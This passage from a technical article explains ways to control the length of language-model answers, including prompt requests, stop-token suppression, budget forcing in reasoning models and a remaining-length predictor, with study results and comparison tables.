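A request for length in the prompt is present from the first token, so it can affect what the model says as well as when it stops. But it only works if the model can follow it. Zhao and colleagues tried several such requests, and none worked with their finetuned Llama-2-7B models.

With Mistral-7B, the researchers lengthened some models' answers by asking for more paragraphs, and shortened those of the model trained on long answers by asking for "as few words as possible". In one comparison, the shortened answers averaged 158 tokens, against 143 for the model trained on the highest-rated examples. The judges still preferred the model trained on long answers.

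Evidence on shortening suggests that planning for a length works better than imposing it at the end. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three chat models on 330 questions. One method asked for a complete answer of about 200 words. Another raised the scores of stop tokens once an answer passed a certain length. The full system used both methods, but raised the stop-token scores only at the end of a sentence or a closed block of text.

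| Method | Reduction in tokens | Answers cut off | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 5.7% | 8.42 |
| Request in the prompt | 45.3% | 0.6% | 8.07 |
| Higher stop-token scores | 32.6% | 59.3% | 7.51 |
| Full system | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.04 |

The request alone shortened the answers more than the higher stop-token scores did, and it reduced quality less. When the researchers cut the original answers to the length of the full system's, quality fell to 6.46. A language model rated the quality, but the difference in cut-off answers does not depend on those ratings.

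The effect of the request ranged from a 17.5% reduction in Mistral-7B to a 68.4% reduction in Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model. A fixed target can also lengthen answers that are already short. In a separate test, the full system lengthened Mistral's answer to a maths question from 183 tokens to 260.

By 2026, leading models were good at meeting minimum lengths, at least for short texts. Zhang and colleagues tested nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a version of LIFEBENCH that measures length in tokens instead of words, with targets from 32 to 1,024 tokens. The models scored between 98.5 and 100 out of 100 when given a minimum, but only 51.5 to 77.9 when given a maximum, so they were much more likely to write too much than too little. EOS suppression is therefore of little use for these models at such lengths, though the results do not extend to documents of many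 thousands of words.

If a model ignores such requests, a program can ask for one section at a time and join the results. LongWriter's plan-then-write method did this to get past GPT-4o's usual limit. Each section ends with its own EOS token, so the model doesn't have to write past the point where it would normally stop.

A program could split a law into sentences for BLOOMZ to translate, which should suit the model because it trained on that kind of input. The model would then have to keep names and legal terms consistent without seeing the whole text, unless the program also supplied the previous sentences. Muennighoff and colleagues did not test this, but it might well have worked better than setting a minimum of 768 tokens.

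### Budget forcing in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, with a special token or other marker between the two. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), which has the same first author as the BLOOMZ paper, introduced budget forcing, a method for controlling the length of the thinking. When the model is about to stop thinking too soon, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait" to the text. To end the thinking early, the program inserts the marker itself.

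The researchers tested their 32-billion-parameter model on a 30-problem version of the 2024 AIME, a maths competition. Extra thinking raised its score from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems. They also found that blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops, which a high minimum length also risks.

Budget forcing has two advantages over plain EOS suppression. After the word "Wait", it is natural for the model to continue by checking its previous steps. The additional text also isn't part of the answer, so if the model repeats itself for 200 tokens and then finds a mistake, the answer improves and the reader need not see the repetition. In a translation or an essay, the reader gets every forced token.

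### Predicting the remaining length

Some newer methods influence every word choice instead of only the decision to stop. The predictor in *Length Value Model* is a smaller model that runs alongside the main one and estimates how much text is still to come. Raw token counts vary too widely to be a good training target, so the predictor learns a value between −1 and 0. If r tokens remain:

value = −(1 − γʳ)

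Zhang and colleagues used γ = 0.997 for their Qwen2.5 models, which gives a value of −0.03 when 10 tokens remain, −0.26 when 100 remain and −0.78 when 500 remain.

At each step, the program takes up to 15 of the main model's most probable next tokens and uses the predictor to estimate the value each would lead to. If the user wants an exact length, the program picks the token whose value is closest to the value for the number of tokens still needed. If the user wants a minimum, it picks the token with the lowest value, which should lead to the longest continuation. So the method can favour a phrase that introduces a new point over one that concludes the answer, long before EOS becomes likely.

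On the token-based version of LIFEBENCH, this raised the exact-length score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 30.9 to 64.8. It also compares well with methods that need several attempts:

| Method | Attempts | Exact-length score | Average error in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | 1 | 30.9 | 71% |
| Best of several answers | 8 | 58.1 | 29% |
| Length predictor | 1 | 64.8 | 44% |
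| Pausing to tell the model its token count | 8 | 66.6 | 16% |
| Repeated revision | 8 | 71.3 | 14% |
| Repeated revision with the predictor | 8 | 83.6 | 6% |

For minimum lengths, the predictor raised the same model's score from 89.1 to 99.5 but slightly lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score, from 94.6 to 93.1. Plain EOS suppression would score 100 on this measure because it can't produce a text that is too short, so the length scores don't show which method writes better long answers. On maths problems, the predictor preserved accuracy better than other ways of shortening solutions, but Zhang and colleagues did not test accuracy when lengthening them.

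The predictor also slows generation. Running it at every step made generation take 4.55 times as long. Skipping it at steps where the main model's next-token prediction was already fairly certain reduced this to 1.9 times. Setting a minimum length adds almost no time per token.
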